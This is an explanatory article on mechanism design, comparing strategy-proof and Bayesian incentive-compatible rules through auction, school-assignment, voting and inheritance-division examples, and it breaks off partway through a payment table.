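# Strategy-proofness and the irrelevance of priors: when truthful reporting needs no beliefs about other participants

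## Mechanisms, private information and two meanings of truthful reporting

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people whose preferences the rule-writer does not know. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an outcome. An auction turns bids into a winner and a price, and a city's school-assignment system turns families' rankings into school places. The organiser must rely on these reports, but participants may gain by misreporting. For example, a buyer may bid less than a painting is worth to her, or a family may leave a popular school off its list.

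A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if truthful reporting is at least as good for each participant as any other report, whatever the others report. A less demanding condition, *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, holds if truthful reporting is best on average when the others are also truthful and what they want follows a stated probability distribution. Only the second condition requires participants to know or guess anything about one another.

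*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the framework to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960, Hurwicz described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. He brought incentives into the framework in 1972 by introducing the notion of incentive compatibility.

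### What participants know about themselves and about each other

Economists call a participant's private information her *type*. In an auction for a single painting, a bidder's type can be one number, the most she would pay. In school assignment, a student's type is how she values the schools. A *report* is the type a participant claims to have, and it may be false.

Private knowledge can concern more than one's own tastes. *Mechanism Design*, a dissertation chapter that sets out the standard definitions, gives the example of a bidder who alone knows that the painting for sale is a forgery. The other bidders would value the painting differently if they knew this. The assumption of *private values* rules out such cases by requiring that a participant's utility from an outcome depend only on her own type. We assume private values from here on, so the others matter to a participant only because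 their reports affect what she gets and pays.

She does not know those reports in advance, but she may have a *belief* about them, meaning a probability distribution over the others' types and hence over their reports. Such beliefs lead to a regress, which Harsanyi (1967) set out to remove in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. If two rival sellers don't know each other's costs, the best price for one depends on what she thinks the other's costs are, what she thinks the other thinks about hers, and so on without end.

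Harsanyi replaced the whole sequence with a single probability distribution. In his model, chance draws a type for every player from a distribution they all know, and each player then sees only her own type. This distribution is the *prior*, and it is a *common prior* because every player starts from it. Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), had already described bidding in much this way, as a parlour game in which each player draws a card with her value on it from a deck whose composition everyone knows.

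A participant's belief about the others' types is the prior conditioned on her own type. If types are drawn independently, she learns nothing about the others' types from her own. If they are correlated, a high value of her own may lead her to expect the others to have high values too.

The common prior is a strong assumption. The lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* assume that both the mechanism's designer and the players know the distribution. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, observe that the standard private-value analysis of auctions simply equates each bidder's belief about her competitors with the common prior.

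### Two auctions, and a bid as a lottery

In a *first-price auction*, every bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. A *second-price auction* works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 90, 70 and 40, the winner pays 90 under the first-price rule and 70 under the second-price rule. Vickrey compared the two in a 1961 article, where he called the first-price rule the "top-price" method. Economists often call the second-price auction the Vickrey auction.

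Suppose a bidder values a painting at 80 and faces one rival in a first-price auction. Because she does not know the rival's bid, her own bid determines only a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. If she thinks the rival is equally likely to bid 30 or 60, a bid of 31 gives her an equal chance of gaining 49 (her value of 80 minus the 31 she pays) or nothing. A bid of 61 gives her a sure gain of 19.

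The standard way to compare such lotteries is by *expected utility*, the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If her utility is just her gain in money, the bid of 31 has an expected utility of 24.5 and the bid of 61 has one of 19, so she should bid low. If she instead thinks that the rival will bid 60 with probability 0.8, the expected utility of the low bid falls to 9.8 while that of the high bid stays at 19. She should now bid high, although the painting is worth the same to her as before.

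This calculation makes two assumptions. The first is that utility rises linearly with money. Vickrey also assumed this, to set aside attitudes to risk, but expected utility in general does not require it. The second, which is part of expected utility itself, is that the value of each outcome does not depend on a reference point, such as what the bidder had expected to happen.

### The two conditions in symbols

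Fix one participant. Let *t* be her true type, *r* the type she reports, and *s* the list of everybody else's reports. Write *x*(*r*, *s*) for the outcome that the rules produce from these reports, including any payments, and *u*(*t*, *x*) for her utility from outcome *x* when her type is *t*. The mechanism is strategy-proof if, for each participant,

*u*(*t*, *x*(*t*, *s*)) ≥ *u*(*t*, *x*(*r*, *s*)) for every *t*, every *r* and every *s*.

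The left side is her payoff from reporting truthfully, and the right side is her payoff from some other report, with the others' reports held fixed. The inequality must hold for every list of reports the others could submit, including unlikely and untruthful ones.

For Bayesian incentive compatibility, let *p*(*s* | *t*) be the probability that a participant of type *t*, starting from the prior, gives to the others' having the types in *s*. The condition supposes that the others are truthful, so *s* is at once the list of their types and the list of their reports. It requires, for each participant,

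Σ *p*(*s* | *t*) · *u*(*t*, *x*(*t*, *s*)) ≥ Σ *p*(*s* | *t*) · *u*(*t*, *x*(*r*, *s*)) for every *t* and every *r*,

where both sums run over all the lists *s*. In words, the truth gives her at least as much expected utility as any other report, provided that the prior is right and nobody else lies. If a mechanism itself uses chance, for instance to break ties, both conditions also average over its random draws.

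Only the second condition contains *p*, so a participant in a strategy-proof mechanism needs no beliefs about the others. Strategy-proofness is also the stricter requirement. Suppose there are two other participants with three possible types each, so *s* can take nine values. For each type and each lie it could tell, strategy-proofness imposes nine inequalities. Bayesian incentive compatibility imposes only one, a weighted average of the nine, so it allows a lie that benefits the participant for some values of *s* as long as the lie does enough harm to the participant for the others.

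An artificial auction has the weaker property without the stronger. There are two bidders, and each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, independently of the other's. The rules are that both report their values, and that the one with the higher report wins and pays half of what she reported. Take a bidder whose value is 80, and suppose that her rival is truthful:

| Her report | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Expected utility |
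|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 50 | 30 |
| 80 (truthful) | 0.8 | 40 | 32 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |

No other report gets her more than 32, and the same algebra works for every other value she might have, so the auction is Bayesian incentive compatible under this prior. But it is not strategy-proof, because against a rival who reports 20 she would do better to report 21. She would still win, and she would pay 10.50 instead of 40.

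This auction is a first-price auction in which the organiser calculates each bidder's bid from the value she reports. Vickrey found that when all *N* values come independently from one such flat distribution, each bidder in a first-price auction bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of her value in *equilibrium*, meaning that no bidder can gain by changing her own way of bidding while the others keep to theirs. With two bidders, the equilibrium bid is half her value, which is what the organiser bids for her under the half-price rule.

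According to the *revelation principle*, any outcomes that participants who maximise expected utility reach in an equilibrium of some mechanism can also be reached in a truthful equilibrium of a *direct mechanism*, in which each participant only reports a type. The organiser collects the reports and then plays the original mechanism on each participant's behalf, using her equilibrium strategy for the type she reported.

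The Royal Swedish Academy credits the first version of the revelation principle to Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*. Several economists, including Roger Myerson, later extended it to Bayesian equilibrium. The principle lets theorists determine what any mechanism could achieve, however elaborate its set of messages, by studying only mechanisms in which people report their types truthfully.

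### What "dominant" means here

Strategy-proofness is also called *dominant-strategy incentive compatibility*. The word "dominant" causes some confusion because game theory textbooks use it for something stronger. A *strictly dominant* strategy does better than every alternative in all circumstances. A *weakly dominant* one never does worse than an alternative and does better in at least one circumstance. In mechanism design, the term means "always optimal", or an "always best response" in the wording of *Stable Mechanisms* (2026). *Mechanism Designs for Stochastic Resources for Renewable Energy Integration* (2012) points out that the strategy doesn't have to do strictly better than an alternative in any circumstance.

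The extreme case is a mechanism that ignores all bids and gives the painting to the oldest bidder for free. Truthful bidding is always optimal there, but so is every other way of bidding. Untruthful reports can also be harmless in practical mechanisms, such as those used for school admissions. An applicant who has no chance of a place at some school, however she ranks it, may lose nothing by moving it to the bottom of her list. Strategy-proofness guarantees that a truthful report is optimal, but other reports can be equally good.

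### Two ways to assign places without money

School-assignment systems usually cannot use prices. Each applicant submits a *rank-order list*, a ranking of the schools, and the rules assign places based on these lists, either alone or together with the schools' priorities over applicants.

*Serial dictatorship* is the simplest such mechanism. The organiser puts the applicants in an order, fixed beforehand or drawn at random, then gives each applicant in turn the highest school on her list that still has a seat. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are competing for two schools, West and East, with one seat each. Ann and Ben prefer West to East, Cal prefers East to West, and all three would take either school over none. If the order is Ann, Ben, Cal, then Ann gets West, Ben gets East because West is full, and Cal gets no seat.

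*Deferred acceptance* also takes account of priorities. It comes from Gale and Shapley's *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013). They had in mind colleges with waiting lists and applicants who feared, "perhaps not without reason", that naming a college as their third choice would hurt their chances there. In the version in which applicants propose, each applicant first applies to the school at the top of her list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to the next school on their lists, and each school again holds those with the highest priority among its new applicants and the ones it already holds. Places become final only when every applicant either is held by a school or has run out of schools to try.

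Let Ann, Ben and Cal have the same preferences as before and report them truthfully. West gives priority to Cal, then Ann, then Ben. East gives priority to Ben, then Cal, then Ann.

| Round | Applications | West holds | East holds | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann and Ben to West, Cal to East | Ann | Cal | Ben |
| 2 | Ben to East | Ann | Ben | Cal |
| 3 | Cal to West | Cal | Ben | Ann |
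| 4 | Ann to East | Cal | Ben | Ann |

Cal ends up at West, Ben at East, and Ann without a place. West held Ann's first application for two rounds but never accepted it, and Ben's rejection in the first round started the chain of events that led West to reject her.

Both of these mechanisms are strategy-proof for the applicants, and the second-price auction is strategy-proof for its bidders. The first-price auction is not strategy-proof, because a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even when she wins. In deferred acceptance, the claim covers only the applicants, because the schools' priorities are fixed in advance and the schools make no strategic choices.

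Ben and Cal both got their second choice and would like to swap with each other. But Ben would then hold a seat at West, where Ann has higher priority than he does, and Ann would rather go to West than have no place. Economists call a complaint like Ann's *justified envy*, and Gale and Shapley called an assignment that leads to such a complaint *unstable*. They proved that deferred acceptance always ends in a stable assignment, and that no other stable assignment is better for any applicant.

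## The case for dominant strategies: no beliefs about others are needed

No belief about the others can give a participant in a strategy-proof mechanism a reason to lie. The proof is short. For every list *s* of the others' reports, her utility from reporting her true type *t* is at least as high as her utility from any other report *r*. Let *q*(*s*) be the probability that the participant gives to the list *s*. Probabilities are never negative, so the inequality survives when we multiply both sides by *q*(*s*), and it survives again when we add up over all the lists:

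Σ *q*(*s*) · *u*(*t*, *x*(*t*, *s*)) ≥ Σ *q*(*s*) · *u*(*t*, *x*(*r*, *s*)).

The left side is her expected utility from reporting the truth, and the right side is her expected utility from reporting *r*. The argument works for any *q*. It could be the common prior or a guess based on last year's results, and it could be wrong. Two participants could also hold contradictory beliefs. Since *q* is a distribution over reports, she may expect the others to lie. Bayesian incentive compatibility is the special case in which *q* comes from the stated prior and the others are truthful. The argument requires only that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, with utilities that don't depend on *q*.

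### From every belief back to strategy-proofness

The converse also holds. Suppose that truthful reporting is best for a participant under every belief she could have about the others' types, provided that they report truthfully. One such belief is certainty that their types are those in a particular list *s*. The sum then has only one term, and the condition on expected utility becomes the inequality for *s*. Repeating this for every list gives all the inequalities that strategy-proofness requires. Assuming that the others are truthful loses no generality, because in a direct mechanism any list of reports is also a possible list of types.

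Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, put the same argument geometrically. Expected utility is linear in beliefs, and any belief is a weighted average of extreme points, each of which assigns probability one to a single list of the others' reports. If truthful reporting is best at every extreme point, it is therefore best under any belief.

The proof assumes complete certainty about others' reports, which is unusual, but much weaker beliefs can also make lying profitable. In the half-price auction described earlier, the bidder with a value of 80 gains an extra 29.50 by reporting 21 if her rival reports 20. Against any other report, the lie costs her at most 40, the amount she would gain by winning with a truthful report. So lying raises her expected gain if she thinks there is at least a 58% chance that the rival will report 20.

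In some settings, a designer who is even slightly unsure of the prior needs a strategy-proof mechanism. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model* (Dasgupta and Mishra, 2020) studies lotteries that allocate objects without money. If all rankings of the objects are equally likely, truthful reporting is best on average in a large class of these mechanisms, including the probabilistic serial mechanism, where everyone accumulates probability shares of their favourite remaining object at the same speed. Dasgupta and Mishra then require truthfulness to hold for all priors close to a given one, still assuming that participants' preferences are independent and identically distributed. Any mechanism that meets this requirement and a mild monotonicity condition is strategy-proof.

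### The general theorem

The proof above held a participant's preferences fixed and let her beliefs vary. The standard Bayesian model does not allow this, because it attaches a particular belief to each type. Artemov, Kunimoto and Serrano (2013) point out in *Robust virtual implementation* that the model also assumes that the designer and all participants know which combinations of preferences and beliefs are possible.

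Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, dropped that assumption. They asked when a designer who wants truthful reporting to be an equilibrium, whatever the participants believe about one another, must use a mechanism with *ex post incentive compatibility*. This condition means that a participant who learned everybody's true type would not want to change her own truthful report, provided that the others had reported truthfully too. If *u*(*t*, *s*, *x*) is her utility when her own type is *t* and the others' types are *s*, the condition is

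*u*(*t*, *s*, *x*(*t*, *s*)) ≥ *u*(*t*, *s*, *x*(*r*, *s*)) for every *t*, every *r* and every *s*.

There is no probability in this formula, but *s* is now both what the others report and something that may affect how much she likes the outcome, so the others have to be truthful. If a rival who knows that a painting is a forgery reports that it is genuine, a bidder may pay for something she doesn't want. With private values, the others' types affect her only through their reports, so ex post incentive compatibility is the same as strategy-proofness.

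Bergemann and Morris proved that the two requirements are equivalent in what they call *separable* environments. Roughly, an outcome in these environments has a common part, which the designer's goal fixes completely, and a private part for each participant, such as a payment, which the designer can choose independently of the other private parts. An environment is separable, for example, if the designer wants exactly one outcome for each list of types, or if utility is linear in money and payments are unrestricted.

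The equivalence can fail if the payments have to add up to zero, because what one participant pays then limits what the others can receive. It can also fail if the designer would accept any of several outcomes, because her choice among them can then depend on what participants believe. This can make truthful reporting possible under every belief even when no rule that ignores beliefs would do so. Morris and Bergemann (2004), in the working-paper version of *Robust Mechanism Design*, show that in settings where utility is linear in money, the designer can fully extract the participants' beliefs. She then only has to distinguish between people who share a belief but differ in their preferences.

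The private-values result is older and goes back to Ledyard (1978), *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*. Gibbard, Satterthwaite, Hurwicz and others had already shown that under most rules for group decisions somebody can gain by misreporting. Ledyard showed that a designer who wants truthful reporting under all possible beliefs cannot rely on people knowing too little about each other to exploit the rules, because truthful reporting must then be a dominant strategy.

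### Choosing from a menu

The algebra shows that beliefs drop out, and a participant's *menu* explains why. Her menu is the set of outcomes she can reach by varying her own report while the others' reports stay fixed, so her report cannot change it. A mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when, whatever the others report, the truth gets her an outcome she likes at least as much as any other on her menu. She usually doesn't know which menu she faces, but under such a mechanism she doesn't need beliefs about the others' reports to know that truthful reporting is optimal.

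In a second-price auction with a highest rival bid of 70, a bidder's menu is to buy the painting for 70 or get nothing. She buys it if she bids above 70 and gets nothing if she bids below. A strategy-proof auction cannot offer a bidder the painting at two different prices when the rivals' bids are the same. If it did, a bidder whose truthful report led to the higher price would instead submit the report that led to the lower one. The rivals' bids must therefore determine the price, and her own bid can only determine whether she buys at that price.

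The half-price auction breaks this rule. When the rival reports 20, the menu includes the painting at every price from just above 10 up to 50. A bidder who values it at 80 would prefer the lowest price, but she pays 40 if she reports truthfully. To get the lowest price, she would have to know, or guess, that the rival reported 20.

School places work the same way without prices. In serial dictatorship, an applicant's menu is whatever the earlier applicants left. In deferred acceptance, it is her *attainable* schools, meaning those she would get by ranking them first, plus the option of no place. In the earlier example, Cal could attain only West and Ben could attain only East, and their truthful lists got them those places even though each had ranked the other school first. Ann could attain neither. If she tried to play safe by ranking East first, Cal would beat her to East. West would then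 hold her until Ben displaced Cal from East and Cal displaced her from West.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) traces the menu idea through two literatures that at first did not cite each other. In the West, Hammond described incentive-compatible mechanisms for large economies in terms of menus in 1979. Rochet's "taxation principle", by which a schedule of charges for each outcome can replace the report, followed in 1985. In Moscow, Burkov and Lerner had published a closely related "fair play principle" in 1970. By 1985 the Soviet work included a version for a finite number of participants, in which each participant's menu depends on what the others report.

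### The same bidder in two auctions

A bidder values a painting at 60 and faces one rival. At first she thinks the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100. In a first-price auction, a bid of *b* wins with probability *b*/100 and gains her 60 − *b* if it wins. Her expected gain is (60 − *b*) · *b*/100, which is largest at *b* = 30.

Then she hears that the rival is keener than she thought, and now expects a bid anywhere between 40 and 100. A bid of 30 can no longer win. For bids between 40 and 60, her expected gain is (60 − *b*) · (*b* − 40)/60, which is largest at *b* = 50, two thirds more than her previous best bid of 30.

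In a second-price auction she should bid 60 both times. Bidding lower changes the outcome only when the rival's bid falls between her bid and 60, and then she loses a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her. Bidding higher changes the outcome only when the rival's bid falls between 60 and her bid, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. The table shows her expected gain from four bids.

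| Bid | First-price, rival 0 to 100 | First-price, rival 40 to 100 | Second-price, rival 0 to 100 | Second-price, rival 40 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.00 | 0 | 13.50 | 0 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 1.67 | 17.50 | 2.50 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 18.00 | 3.33 |
| 70 | −7.00 | −5.00 | 17.50 | 2.50 |

In the second-price auction, her belief about the rival affects how much she expects to gain but not what she should bid. The news about the rival lowers her expected gain from 18 to 3.33.

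An organiser can make a first-price auction truthful by calculating the equilibrium bids on the bidders' behalf, as the half-price rule does. But the construction described in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) takes the prior as an input, so the auction has to change when the prior changes. The half-price rule suits two bidders with values between 0 and 100. If both values instead lie between 40 and 100, a bidder with a value of 60 who faces a truthful rival gains 10 on average by reporting truthfully and 13.33 by reporting 80. To restore truthfulness, the organiser would have to charge the winner halfway between 40 and her report.

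### Reasons for wanting rules that need no beliefs

The best-known argument comes from a 1987 passage by the economist Robert Wilson, which Artemov and colleagues quote at the head of their article. Wilson thought game theory was strongest when it analysed trading rules, because participants do have common knowledge of those. It was weaker when it assumed common knowledge of other things, such as one player's probability assessment of another's preferences. He expected progress to come from "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". Economists now call this programme the *Wilson doctrine*. A strategy-proof mechanism with private values largely satisfies it, because each participant needs to know only the rules and her own preferences.

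One can accept Wilson's complaint without dropping all assumptions about beliefs. Artemov and colleagues point out that a designer may know enough from experience or research to rule out some beliefs. This helps only if she can rule out enough of them. They find that if she excludes only a set of beliefs with measure zero, the incentive constraints are as restrictive as ex post incentive compatibility.

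School choice provides a fairness argument as well. Many cities have used the *Boston mechanism*, in which each school admits applicants who ranked it first, then those who ranked it second, and so on, with every admission final. A family that ranks a popular school first and misses out may find its second choice already full. Ranking a less popular school first can be wiser, but a family can judge this only if it knows the rules and roughly how many others will apply to each school. In a 2008 model by Pathak and Sönmez, sophisticated students benefit from the Boston mechanism and naive students suffer from it. A strategy-proof mechanism removes the penalty for being naive, because even a well-informed family can do no better than submit its true ranking, as an uninformed family would do anyway.

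Families who strategise can also make mistakes. In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms*, Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2018) surveyed 417 households with children about to enter high school in New Haven, Connecticut, and linked their answers to the district's placement records. The district used the Boston mechanism or something very close to it. Interviewers visited families at home in 2015 and 2017 and asked about their preferences, their understanding of the rules and how likely they thought admission would be if they submitted various hypothetical lists.

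Fewer families described key features of the mechanism correctly than would have by guessing at random. Their estimates of their admission chances were off by 37 percentage points on average, and they tended to underestimate how much ranking a school lower reduces the chance of getting in. They still acted on these estimates, and 32% ranked a school other than their favourite first. Among families with the same real chances, those in the most optimistic quarter were 17 percentage points more likely to rank their favourite first than those in the least optimistic quarter. Real chances made no difference among families with the same perceived chances.

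Kapor and colleagues then estimated a model of how families choose schools and used it to simulate a switch to deferred acceptance with truthful lists. The average gain was equivalent to cutting 3.9 miles from each trip to school, which is 27% of what families gained from the existing system compared with attending their neighbourhood school. Poorer households gained more. When they instead assumed that all families had accurate beliefs, as most earlier studies had done, the same switch appeared to make families worse off, by the equivalent of adding 1.8 miles to each trip. Well-informed families can lose from the switch because the Boston mechanism lets them show how strongly they prefer one school to another, which a plain ranking does not.

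This is probably the most direct evidence that needing beliefs about others harms participants, though the figures for deferred acceptance come from a simulation. The result held when the researchers let families depart from truthful reporting in various ways, but it depends on families' errors persisting. If every family could be as well informed as the theory assumes, the simulated gain under the existing rules would be 4.5 miles, slightly more than the gain from switching to deferred acceptance. However, families who used the district's information resources did not have more accurate beliefs than the rest.

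### The organiser may still need a prior

Participants in a strategy-proof mechanism don't need a prior, but the organiser may still want one to choose among such mechanisms. A seller who runs a second-price auction can set a *reserve price*, a minimum below which she keeps the painting. Truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy because the reserve works like one more rival bid, but the best reserve depends on what she thinks the bidders' values are.

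With a single bidder, the reserve is a take-it-or-leave-it price. If the bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, a reserve of *r* sells with probability (100 − *r*)/100, so expected revenue is *r* · (100 − *r*)/100. The maximum is 25, at *r* = 50. If values run from 50 to 150 instead, the expected revenue from a reserve of at least 50 is *r* · (150 − *r*)/100, and the maximum is 56.25, at *r* = 75. A seller who confused the two cases would earn less on average, getting 18.75 from a reserve of 75 in the first market or 50 from a reserve of 50 in the second.

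The same reserves are best with any number of bidders, if their values come independently from the same distribution. A small increase in the reserve matters only when all but one of the bidders have values below it. The seller then either collects a little more from the remaining bidder or loses the sale, which is the same trade-off as with one bidder.

In 2007, Chung and Ely gave a reason for a seller who has a prior about values not to exploit what bidders believe about one another. In Novikov's summary, their seller knows how values are distributed but knows nothing about the bidders' beliefs, and she judges each auction by how it would do under the beliefs that are worst for her. If the distribution of values meets a regularity condition, no auction does better by this standard than the best dominant-strategy auction.

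Zhang and Zhou explain why, and extend the result. Under the regularity condition, bidders who value the painting equally all have the same most tempting lie, reporting the next lower value, even if they hold different beliefs about their rivals. The seller therefore cannot weaken the temptation by asking about beliefs and treating these bidders differently. Asking can sometimes help her when different beliefs make different lies tempting. Zhang and Zhou have a similar result for votes between two options. Again under a regularity condition, a planner who knows nothing about voters' beliefs can do no better than a generalised form of majority voting.

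The weight of this argument depends on whether a seller should plan for the worst. A seller who thinks the worst-case beliefs are unlikely may prefer to risk using an auction that does better under more plausible ones. Novikov notes that the justification of the worst-case criterion is still an open question in the survey literature.

### Where participants' beliefs still matter

The argument so far applies to a participant who already knows her own preferences. Learning them can take time or money, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what the others will do. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction knows only that a painting is worth either 40 or 80 to her, with equal chances, and that an expert would tell her which for a fee of 5. Without the expert, she should bid her average value of 60. If the rival bids 20, the advice is worth nothing, because she wins with or without it and the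 price is below either value. If the rival bids 90, it is also worth nothing, because she loses either way. If the rival bids 60, the advice is worth 10, because it lets her buy when the painting is worth 80 and stay out when it is worth 40. She should therefore pay the fee if she expects a bid near 60, but not if she expects one near 20 or 90. Families face a similar problem when deciding which schools to visit.

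Beliefs matter even more when others know something about what a participant is getting. Kloosterman and Troyan (2020), in *School choice with asymmetric information*, study a model in which all families care about school quality, but only informed students know their own preferences. These students fill the good schools, so the seats left for uninformed students tend to be at worse ones. An uninformed student who gets a place should therefore think less of the school than she did before. The paper calls this the *curse of acceptance*, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where winning is a sign that the other bidders thought less of the item.

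A student's beliefs about others matter again when they may know more than she does about what a school is worth to her. Suppose three schools, North, South and Hill, have one seat each. Either North or South is good and worth 100 to any student, and the other is bad and worth 20, but an uninformed student cannot tell which is which. Hill is worth 40 to her for certain. North and South are each worth 60 to her on average, so she would rank both above Hill if she considered only these averages. But suppose one other student has higher priority than she does at every school. If he is informed, he takes the good school, and ranking Hill last leaves her with the bad one, worth 20. If he is also uninformed, he takes North or South at random, and the other is still worth 60 to her on average. She should put Hill first if she thinks he is more likely than not to be informed, and last if she thinks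 he is more likely to be uninformed, so no single list is best for every belief she might have about him.

In Kloosterman and Troyan's model, deferred acceptance is no longer strategy-proof, and its outcome may not be stable. It can leave uninformed students worse off than they would be without any school choice. They propose giving each student a *secure school*, one where her priority is high enough to guarantee her a seat if she ranks it first. This makes the outcome stable again and protects the uninformed students. The mechanism is still not strategy-proof, but students have simple equilibrium strategies.

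Even ex post incentive compatibility, which allows for such shared information, leaves open whether everyone will report truthfully. In a 2009 result that Novikov summarises, Bergemann and Morris measured how hard this is to ensure. In their linear model, each of *n* participants cares about her own type plus γ times the sum of the others' types. Truthful reporting can be an equilibrium under all beliefs as long as γ is below 1. To exclude every other outcome that rational participants might reach, whatever they believe, γ must lie between −1/(*n* − 1) and 1/(*n* − 1), or between −1/4 and 1/4 with five participants.

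Private values do not remove this problem entirely, because a participant can have more than one dominant strategy. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) tests such a case in an experiment. Two workers each report whether they are a beginner or an expert, and their reports determine their tasks and pay. A beginner gets 4 if her colleague claims to be an expert and 2 if the colleague claims to be a beginner, whatever she reports herself. Telling the truth and lying are therefore both dominant strategies for her, but two beginners get 4 each if both lie and 2 each if both tell the truth. A beginner who would lie to return a colleague's favour has to guess whether the colleague will lie for her. Following a theorem that Repullo proved in 1985, the paper shows that the employer cannot avoid this problem by choosing a different mechanism, because any mechanism that achieves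 her aim whatever the workers believe also has an equilibrium with the outcome the workers prefer.

The researchers ran the experiment with 159 people at Texas A&M University. Some participants had to type a sentence such as "I am an expert", and others chose between neutrally labelled options with the same consequences. When a misreport meant typing an outright lie, participants moved away from the workers' preferred outcome and towards the truth. The researchers also added a third option, to leave the question blank, so lying was no longer a dominant strategy, but this had a smaller effect.

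Finally, participants have to know that the mechanism is strategy-proof. Sun and He (2026), in *Truth-Telling and Information Design in School Choice Problems*, consider students who are unsure which version of deferred acceptance they face. Truthful lists are always optimal when students propose, but may not be when schools make the offers. Suppose Ann prefers West and Ben prefers East, but West gives priority to Ben and East gives priority to Ann. If the schools make the offers and both students are truthful, West offers its seat to Ben, East offers its seat to Ann, and both accept their second choice. If Ann lists only West, she turns East down. East then offers its seat to Ben, who leaves West, and West offers its seat to Ann.

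In the version where students propose, this trick can never help Ann, and she could lose a place by using it if West turned her down. A student who is unsure which version is in use needs beliefs about the rules and the other students to weigh these possibilities. Sun and He find that under certain conditions on these beliefs and on students' preferences, students may misreport even when the strategy-proof version is in use.

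## The case for using priors: what Bayesian mechanisms gain and risk

Few rules make truthful reporting optimal against every list of reports from the other participants, including lists that almost never occur. A designer with a good estimate of what people want may therefore prefer a Bayesian mechanism.

### Voting without money

The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which Gibbard proved in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975, covers voting rules that can produce at least three outcomes and let voters rank them in any order. If such a rule uses no randomness and is strategy-proof, it is a dictatorship, meaning one fixed voter always gets her favourite outcome. The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options, because there are too few outcomes. Nor does it apply to serial dictatorship or deferred acceptance, because applicants care only about their own places, which rules out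 most rankings of whole assignments.

Suppose a committee of three is choosing between a bridge, a tunnel and building nothing. Each member votes for one option, the option with the most votes wins, and nothing is built if all three votes differ. Fay likes the bridge best and the tunnel second. If one of the others votes for the tunnel and the other votes to build nothing, an honest vote for the bridge means nothing is built. Fay would do better by voting for the tunnel, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

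A prior can make honest voting the best choice under this rule. If all rankings are equally likely, so are the three ways the other two members can split. An honest vote gets Fay the bridge in two of these cases and nothing in the third. A vote for the tunnel gets her the tunnel in two cases and nothing in the third, so honesty is her better choice even if she likes the tunnel almost as much as the bridge. The same reasoning works for every other ranking.

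But a small change in Fay's beliefs can make lying her better choice. Suppose each of the others votes for the bridge with probability 0.32, for the tunnel with probability 0.34, and for nothing with probability 0.34. The split in which lying helps Fay is now slightly more likely than either of the others, so she should vote for the tunnel if it is worth more than 97% as much to her as the bridge.

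In 2004, Majumdar and Sen showed that this is a general problem. They required truthful voting to be best on average for a voter under any utilities that fit the voter's ranking. When all rankings are equally likely, many reasonable rules meet this requirement. But for almost all other priors under which voters' rankings are independent, dictatorships are the only rules that meet it and always choose an option that everyone ranks first. Priors help more if the designer also knows something about how strongly voters feel. If nobody valued their second choice more than half as much as their first, the small shift in Fay's beliefs would not matter.

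### Money that has to stay in the group

Payments make many more strategy-proof rules possible, including the second-price auction, but someone has to receive the money. Suppose Dana and Eli have inherited a painting. Dana values it at 20 or 80 and Eli at 10 or 50, with all four combinations equally likely. They want the painting to go to whoever values it more and any payments to stay in the family.

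The second-price rule achieves only the first aim, because the winner's payment has to go to an outsider. If Dana's payment went to Eli, Eli could raise it by exaggerating. The payment averages 22.50, a large part of the painting's average value of 57.50 to the sibling who gets it.

Giving each sibling a rebate that depends only on the other's report would preserve truthfulness, but such rebates cannot always return all the money. When the reports (Dana's first) are 20 and 10, the payment is 10, and when they are 80 and 50, it is 50, so the rebates in these two cases would have to total 60. When the reports are 20 and 50, the payment is 20, and when they are 80 and 10, it is 10, so the rebates would have to total 30. Both pairs of cases involve the same four rebates, two for Dana and two for Eli, which cannot total both 60 and 30.

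In the late 1970s, Green and Laffont showed that this problem is general. If participants may place any value on each outcome, every efficient strategy-proof scheme charges each participant for the loss she causes the others, plus or minus an amount her own report cannot affect. No such scheme balances the budget for every list of reports.

The range of possible values matters here. If Dana and Eli could have only the values above, Dana could own the painting and offer it to Eli at a fixed price of 35. This is strategy-proof and efficient, and no money leaves the family. But if Dana could also value the painting at 40, she would refuse to sell it to Eli at 35 even when it was worth 50 to him.

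### Charging for the expected effect on others

In 1979, Arrow and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet described the *expected-externality mechanism*, which uses the prior to solve the budget problem. Each participant receives a payment from the others equal to the benefit her report brings them, averaged over their possible types.

If Dana reports 20, Eli gets the painting whenever he values it at 50, which is worth 25 to him on average. If she reports 80, he never gets it. Eli therefore pays Dana 25 if she reports 20 and nothing if she reports 80. By the same calculation, Dana gets an average value of 50 if Eli reports 10 and 40 if he reports 50. Only the difference between these values affects his incentives, so Dana can pay him 10 if he reports 10 and nothing otherwise.

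| Dana's report | Eli's report | Who gets the painting | Net payment from Eli to Dana | Payment to an outsider under the second-price rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | Dana | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | Eli | 25 | 20 |
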